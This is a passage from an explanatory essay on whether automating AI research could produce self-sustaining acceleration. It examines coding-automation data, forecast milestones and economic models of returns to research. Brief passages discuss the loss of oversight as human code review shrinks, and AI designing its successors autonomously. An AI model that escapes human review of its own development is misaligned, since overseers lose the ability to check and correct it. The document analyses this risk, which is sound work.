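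This is a fair reply, because Amdahl's law does assume that the job stays the same. But the example concerns an AI that is good at choosing experiments, and a superhuman coder need only be good at implementing them. For the superhuman coder, the argument has to be that plentiful coding makes experiments take fewer resources or yield more information. Faster coding gives a speed-up of 1.9, so to reach 5 the company would also need to learn about 2.6 times as much in each remaining hour. The midpoints of the authors' other factors multiply to about 2.8, excluding the gain from giving one team all the chips, which partly overlaps with the time saved on coding. A fivefold speed-up is therefore possible even if coding originally takes up only half the time, but more than half of the speed-up (on a logarithmic scale) comes from guesses about better experiments.

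Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, mainly challenges the later speed-ups. Newman argues that AI could speed up AI research hundreds or thousands of times only if it sped up nearly all of its many activities, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Choosing better experiments can make up for slowness in some of these activities, but probably not all. Newman also expects AI systems to develop this skill late, which would leave less advanced systems with no good way to compensate for their weaknesses.

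In the comments, one of the forecast's authors replied that the estimates already accounted for bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research. Newman agreed that the objection came largely from misunderstanding the milestones.

The definition answers the objection but makes the milestone harder to reach, because an AI with no weak spots is harder to build than one with a few. Someone who shares Newman's worry can therefore accept the speed-up of 25 and expect the milestone to arrive much later. The objection still applies to the superhuman coder, because its definition covers only coding and slow work elsewhere can still hold it back.

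Computing power is a separate constraint, because AI research needs a great many experiments and they all compete for the same chips. Pure mathematics needs few experiments, and the same commenter expected it to advance more than 1,000 times as fast if a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times normal speed. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a speed-up of 2,500 might require. The AI could choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment, though any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

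Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview that, in the AI Futures Project's newer model, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research by something like 15 times if research taste and the supply of chips stayed the same. That limit is higher than the 2025 figure of 5 times, but it assumes an infinite supply of coders. To go faster, the company would need better ideas about what to test or more chips to test them on.

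### What happened as AI took over the coding

In January 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved for its codebase, according to Chan and colleagues. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who published these figures for Anthropic in June 2026, also reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

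If the total amount of code merged per engineer grew eightfold, AI's 80% share was more than six times everything an engineer merged in 2024. The rest was still up to 1.6 times the old total, though some of it came from other automatic tools. Most of the AI's code was therefore in addition to what people had been producing, so the 80% share does not mean that AI had taken over 80% of the work engineers used to do.

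Some of that extra code is valuable, but Anthropic might otherwise have skipped it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Favaro and Clark cite these fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save anyone four years of work. They call the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

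In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare how much they produced with its best model to how much they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This is a better measure of productivity than lines of code, but it is self-reported, and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat smaller.

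A company can also write code faster than it can use it. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Even if coding there really had become eight times as fast, research in which coding used to take half the time would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall, by Amdahl's law.

AI progress sped up in these years, but coding automation can't explain all of it. Epoch AI dates the faster growth of its capabilities index to April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The timing of the later kink, around the release of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, fits coding automation better because AI agents were writing much more of the code by then, though a better training method could also have caused it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence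 explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic argue that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only occasionally from a great idea. An AI with poor research taste could therefore still speed up a large part of the work, which is a good reason not to dismiss the gains. In one of their tests, a model rewrites code that trains a small AI so that it runs as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these numbers are a poor guide to the cost of training a real model. But AI far surpassed people at this research task, which had a fixed goal and a clear score.

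Judgement lags behind. Models often chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers in a test that used moments when the researchers had gone wrong. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

### How the forecasts moved

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which was earlier than most of the forecasters' own medians.

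| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

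FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to *Timelines Forecast*, used the same benchmark as the other contributors, a set of realistic AI research tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. It disagreed with them about how long it would take to get from an AI that had mastered these tasks to one that could replace engineers. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Schwarz attributes the largest difference, 14 months, to work without quick feedback. If a software project takes people six months, checking whether an AI has done it well may take months too, which slows down training. FutureSearch also added 8 months for very large codebases, 7 for cost and speed, and 10 for other problems, such as coordination among agents.

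In May 2025, Lifland revised the two models behind the original forecast, and their median dates moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the original models did. The AI Futures Project attributes this change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains the old model's main error. When AI made research twice as productive, the model doubled the pace of software progress. But by the time AI provides that boost, researchers have already made many of the easier improvements. If the remaining ones take twice as much work, doubling productivity only keeps the pace where it was. The old model therefore overestimated how much the early, partial automation of coding would bring forward full automation. *Takeoff Forecast*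 avoided this error by comparing AI with people at the same stage of progress.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's new date as mid-2030. In its latest update, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier still and said it felt somewhat more confident.

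The change of milestone makes these numbers look steadier than they are. An automated coder is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, so the switch alone should have made Lifland's date earlier, but it moved from 2030 to 2032.

### Coding automation as a breakpoint

The superhuman coder fails the test of stability because its date depends on the two thirties and the 5% in its definition, and on the company's supply of chips and staff. If the definition required 10 times as many agents as engineers instead of 30 times, the company could afford them almost six months earlier, assuming the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year, as FutureSearch expects. If the cost falls fiftyfold a year, the rate Schwarz attributes to the other forecasters, the company could afford them about three months earlier.

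The automated coder milestone avoids those numbers, but it still needs a boundary between coding and the rest of research, and that boundary is blurring. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. But the agents were doing more than coding two years before Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding.

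The superhuman AI researcher doesn't have this boundary problem, because it has to do whatever would otherwise hold up the research. In practice, it is nearly the same breakpoint as the automation of the last human task, with the two thirtyfold requirements added. The later milestones again depend on an arbitrary number, since a superintelligent AI researcher has to exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median.

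Coding automation isn't a sharp breakpoint either. The AI Futures Project calls its milestones natural boundaries between stages, because different forces matter most in each. After the automated coder, for example, progress depends increasingly on research taste. But its model uses the same formulas before and after that milestone, and the benefit of better coding shrinks gradually as chips for experiments run short. Anthropic's code output has had two clear kinks so far, one in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and one in 2026, when it began to work alone for longer. Engineers were still directing and reviewing the work both times.

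Some of the danger also comes before the milestone. In the first weeks of a security programme, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, a skill that is useful to attackers as well as defenders. The danger of losing oversight grows as people read less of the code. A company with an automated coder could still have people choose every research direction, but it would have a strong reason to cut back on human review because AI would produce code so quickly. How much risk the milestone adds depends heavily on whether the company keeps people checking the code, which the definition doesn't specify.

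The automation of coding gives warning, because people can watch it progress for years before it is complete. But the most visible measure, the share of code that AI writes, is already above 80% at Anthropic and has little room to rise. Forecasts also still span many years. In December 2025, Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2085.

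## Returns to research above one

The superhuman coder and the last human task both concern what AI can do. Self-sustaining acceleration also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which Good's 1965 argument left out.

Thorstad quotes Good's argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

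For the explosion to follow, the better machine must take no longer to find the next improvement, even if that improvement is harder to find. Thorstad thinks the next improvement may well be too hard for this, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and not put back. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

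But chips also show that returns to research can be above one even as ideas get harder to find. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years over that period, for about 21 doublings. The industry needed about 18 times as much research effort, or roughly four doublings, to keep up that pace while productivity fell 18-fold. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. If better chips could have done the research, the research workforce would have grown much faster than the problems got harder.

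### The condition for acceleration

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it to study software. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the software level and L is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, L^λ/A^β.

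The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve. If β is zero, the same staff can keep doubling the software level at regular intervals.

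Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's supply of chips stays fixed. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many. AI labour is then proportional to the software level, so L = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = k^λ A^(λ−β).

When the software level doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above one. The elasticity ℰ, which measures how the flow of improvements responds to the software level, is 1 + λ − β in this model. So when AI does all the research, r is above one exactly when ℰ is.

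The ratio r = λ/β is also the number of times the software level doubles when research effort doubles, which makes it possible to estimate. Suppose a field's human workforce L and its software level A each grow at a steady rate. The growth rate of A, L^λ/A^β, is then constant, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that effort here means the total over time, because technology builds on all past work and wouldn't double overnight if the workforce did.

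### Progress below, at and above one

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the start, a company can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

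| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for the first three doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times as much | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the last one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

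Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That may be similar to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

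Human population is a historical example of r above one, and it shows that r need not stay there. Davidson and colleagues point out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways to farm it. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated this trend to an infinite population in 2026. Instead, as Thorstad notes, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

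### Estimates from past research

To estimate r, researchers need records of how software improved and how much effort went into improving it. The best data Erdil and colleagues found were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their summary for Epoch AI, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is slightly below one, but the error is large enough that r could well be above it.

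For four other fields, the only available measure of progress was an average rate of improvement over several years. The estimates of r compare this rate with growth in the number of people publishing papers in the field. They come from a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values for r and narrows it using the data, but each field had only one data point.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
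|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Running time | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computing power for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Running time | 3.5 |

None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from one. For image recognition, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because its data are the best, while Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is closest to the AI systems in question. Both choices are reasonable, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of one. Software still looks more favourable to acceleration than research in general, since estimates for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

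Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later used the same approach for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates from this work lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for image recognition, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above one.

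### Why the estimates could be wrong

All of these fields gained computing power over the same years, so some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from ideas that work well only on larger machines. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which greatly improves performance in large training runs but helps relatively little in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would then be lower than the historical data suggest.

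The number of authors is a rough measure of research labour. Language models borrow ideas from other parts of AI, so counting only language researchers misses some of the people responsible for progress. This biases the estimate of r only if the number of people missed grew at a different rate from the number counted. New fields often grow faster than the older ones around them, in which case a narrow count overstates the growth in effort and makes the estimate too low. A count that is too broad could make it too high.

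Other omissions suggest that r is higher than the estimates. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later gains, such as those from fine-tuning it for particular tasks or giving it better tools. They also don't directly measure how much extra research a more capable model can do. The derivation assumed that doubling the software level doubles AI labour. That is natural if the improvement makes AI cheaper to run, but most AI estimates measure the cost of training. A company that can train models twice as efficiently will often train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still doubles, and they admit that this is questionable.

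Davidson and Tom Houlden try to correct for these problems in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the extra research that more capable models can do | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after initial training | 4 |
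| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy gains that came with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

They first adjust r for how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, which doubles r. The adjustment for hardware scale uses OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's figure was 9 months, so they multiply r by 9/16. Last, they assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits.

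Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above one. Eth and Davidson had earlier put r at about 1 to 4, and at 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson and colleagues give about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. The fairly close agreement among these forecasts adds little evidence, because Davidson worked on all of them and they all draw on the same estimate of 1.4.

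The adjustments also affect the estimate more than the data do. If Davidson and Houlden had left out gains after initial training, their final estimate of r would have been about 0.8. Without the adjustment for more capable models it would have been 0.6, and without the one for hardware scale it would have been 2.1. Each adjustment is plausible, but none is precise enough to show whether r is above or below one.

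### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of the software level therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.

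For the length of the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. They round 8.5 up to nine doublings and add up the times:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that r stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data holds progress back. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. A company that had just automated its research could have far more AI researchers than it has people now, and Forethought's median guess is that software progress would immediately become 8 times as fast.

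If the pattern continued after the 17 months, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation fails well before that point. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. Economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so even the earlier part of the calculation is far outside the range of the evidence.

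A less obvious problem is that the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β, while the data mostly constrain their ratio, r. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r can be estimated from the data but the two exponents can't be estimated separately. Even the 67 years of US productivity data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose, because effort and productivity rose so closely together. In fields where researchers have only an average rate of improvement, their separate values for λ and β must come largely from their initial assumptions.

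The value of 1.40 for λ is surprising. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same r, β is about 0.43 and the tenfold acceleration takes 37 months instead of 17.

Their full median case is slower still, because they assume that cognitive labour accounts for only half of the research input and that computing power, the other half, stays fixed. This reduces the effective λ to 0.3, while β is 0.25. Although r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so a tenfold acceleration would need about 66 doublings. Forethought expects r to fall below one long before then. In this case, most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump in labour, and r above one adds little.

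### What automation changes

The parameter r describes how research responds to effort. Automation doesn't raise r, so it wouldn't start an explosion by pushing r above one. Forethought can therefore estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI has automated anything.

When people do all the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. With a fixed staff and fixed computing power, the growth rate L^λ/A^β therefore falls as software improves, whether r is 0.5 or 5. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI does all the research, better software adds researchers, and r determines whether they are enough to offset the increasing difficulty of further improvements.

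The elasticity ℰ is 1 − β when a fixed human staff does the research and 1 + λ − β when AI does all of it. Automation raises ℰ from about zero to 1.39 with the averages that Chan and colleagues use, and from 0.75 to 1.05 with Davidson and Houlden's median values. In both cases ℰ crosses one because automation closes the loop, and r does not change.

r passing one is therefore not an event on the path of automation. If r is above one today, it has no explosive effect until AI does enough of the research. If r is below one, full automation could make progress much faster at first, but progress would then slow down unless the company added chips. If r does cross one, it will probably be by falling, as the easier improvements run out and software approaches its limits, and that would end the acceleration. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon,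 because r will have had less time to fall.

A natural breakpoint would have to be the point where the feedback loop becomes strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. People could still be doing some of the research then.

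## Self-sustaining acceleration before full automation

If r is above one, automation raises ℰ from below one to above one. Unless the whole increase comes from automating the last task, acceleration becomes self-sustaining while people are still doing some of the research.

A simple case shows where the tipping point might be. Suppose that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly one. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort is proportional to X^α L^(1−α), where X is AI labour and L is the number of human researchers. AI labour grows in proportion to the software level A while L stays fixed, so the growth rate of software is proportional to

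A^(αλ − β).

Progress speeds up once α, the share of tasks AI can do, exceeds β/λ, which equals 1/r. This threshold is 83% of tasks if r is 1.2 and 50% if r is 2. If r is below one, even full automation isn't enough.

If research tasks are complements, as they probably are, the cap set by human-only tasks eventually slows progress if the share of automated tasks stays fixed. To keep accelerating, the company has to keep automating more tasks, and how fast it does so matters.

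A company could therefore pass the tipping point before reaching what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy.

### How feedback loops add up

Cunningham and colleagues trace each route by which better software leads to further improvements and assign an elasticity to every step. The condition they derive for self-sustaining acceleration does not include the automated share.

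Their basic model has two routes from the software level to the next improvement. The first is direct, and its elasticity is the 1 − β of the standard equation, which is below one because ideas get harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% better software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds 0.5% more improvements. The core loop then has a strength of 0.4. If the direct route contributes 0.7, the total is 1.1, and progress keeps accelerating even though people still do part of the research. In general, the condition is

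ℰ = direct effect + (software → capability) × (capability → improvements) > 1.

Because the effects of the steps multiply together, one weak step weakens the whole loop. If every new idea had to wait months for chips, even rapid gains in AI capability would produce few extra improvements.

Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together, because their effects add up. AI might also find ways to run AI systems with less computing power, which would give the company more AI labour from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak at present. They cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on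 human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

### Fifteen percent per index point

To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and rearrange the formula into three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1.

The return to research, which is set to one, plays the same role as r, except that research effort now includes the chips used for experiments as well as people. By one estimate, the software level triples every year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each grown about threefold a year. If both inputs triple, total effort triples regardless of how the company divides its spending between them.

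The last factor comes from comparing models' index scores with the computing power used to train them. Scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of computing power. (The paper gives the slope as 6.5, the gain from multiplying computing power by 2.7.) Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the software level has the same effect as doubling computing power.

With a return to research of one, research effort has to double each time the software level doubles, or progress slows. The 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% per point (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

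For the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The difference is 16 points. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and, for the end, use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. That is a gain of about 9% per point, or 8.7% on the logarithmic scale used for elasticities, so the loop had a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach that threshold, AI would have had to make the staff almost 12 times as productive.

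Even 9% is probably too high. Besides the problems with self-reported gains, the fourfold figure measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the observed uplift, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood disagrees and guesses that making labour about 5 times as fast would be enough. If progress is proportional to research effort and follows a power law between these points, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 on Redwood's, or only 2% to 4% per index point.

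The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of software progress vary a lot. The table shows how the threshold changes with these estimates if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in the software level | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

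Cunningham and colleagues cite sources for all four growth rates. If the highest rate is right, the threshold is below their own estimate of 9%, though still above the 2% to 4%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same progress implies a lower return on that effort, which raises the threshold again.

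An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled the staff's productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would still be 9%, but the last 4 points would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the newest models.

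Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, described the calibration in an earlier version as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a July 2026 note for METR, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The September version still contains no direct measurement of the middle factor, the extra research effort that each index point brings.

### How an acceleration could stall

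ℰ can pass one and later fall back below it. This might happen because AI is good at improving one part of the training process and bad at improving another. Suppose the two parts use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes the first part ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further progress on that part can bring the total gain above a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The same happens if an algorithm is close to its natural limit. For instance, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as fast.

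The calibration also relies on better algorithms being as useful as more chips. Some algorithms only help in large training runs, and one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that software progress had been 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If its supply of chips is fixed, the company might be unable to use some of the algorithms that AI discovers. But companies have been looking for algorithms that suit large training runs because their supply of chips was growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for improvements that work in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

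Experiments could be a tighter constraint. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Two reasonable methods gave opposite answers. When they counted all research computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, so plentiful AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they looked at experiments on the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero. In that case, extra researchers are no use without extra chips, and the core loop stops working if the supply of chips is fixed.

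It is hard to say which method is more accurate, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. As the largest models grow, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer experiments at full scale. But a company short of chips would have a strong reason to find out which small experiments predict the results of large ones.

### Why AI labour and automation must grow together

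Tadepalli leaves experiments out and asks only when AI labour can take the place of human labour. Research output in the model is the same average over tasks as before, with σ below one, and AI progress raises it in two ways. AI labour per unit of computing power grows, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. AI also learns to do more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability. (An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.)

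Take again the company with 1,000 human researchers and σ at 0.5.

| Change | AI labour | Automated share | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99,000 | 90% | 55,000 |
| Ten times the AI labour | 990,000 | 90% | 92,000 |
| More tasks automated | 99,000 | 99% | 100,000 |
| Both | 990,000 | 99% | 917,000 |

Each change alone less than doubles output, while the two together multiply it by almost 17. With more AI labour but no new tasks, output gets close to the cap of 100,000 set by the tasks only people can do. With more tasks but no extra AI labour, the company spreads the same labour over more of the work, and its output can't exceed its total labour of 100,000 researcher-equivalents.

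Since output can never exceed either limit, both limits have to keep rising for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose that a 1% better software level raises AI labour by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Tadepalli's two conditions are

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The efficiency returns and the capability returns both count doublings, as r does. When cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the cap doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up. Even very fast growth in AI labour can't compensate for slow automation, because the extra labour has nothing useful to do, and fast automation can't compensate if AI labour grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get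 harder to find.

In this model, an explosion is possible even though the automated share never reaches 100%. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the cap doubles whenever the human-only share falls by about 24%, whether from 40% to 31% or from 4% to 3.1%. The capability condition requires the human-only share to fall by at least 24% each time cumulative research effort doubles. Because the condition depends on how fast the share changes, no particular share meets it.

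### Tadepalli's estimates

Each condition becomes a ratio of growth rates that people can measure, at least roughly.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Half the weight goes to a study of the falling price of running open-weight models (which anyone can download), after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates based on training. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain a year. The number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07.

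This number could easily have been on the other side of one. One of the four estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it is about a tenth as large as the others. Without that estimate, the efficiency returns would have been 1.26. If Tadepalli had counted the chips used for experiments as part of research effort, the efficiency returns would have been 0.80.

The capability returns are harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's set of tasks with measured human times,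 in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. Dividing by the growth in researchers and allowing for σ gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort therefore cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the cap about 11-fold.

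This estimate is less certain than its distance from one suggests. The 60% figure depends on 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while the research tasks that are automated last may be hard to automate for reasons other than their length. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to tasks of one hour or more, instead of four, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. Also setting σ to zero would have made them about 0.5.

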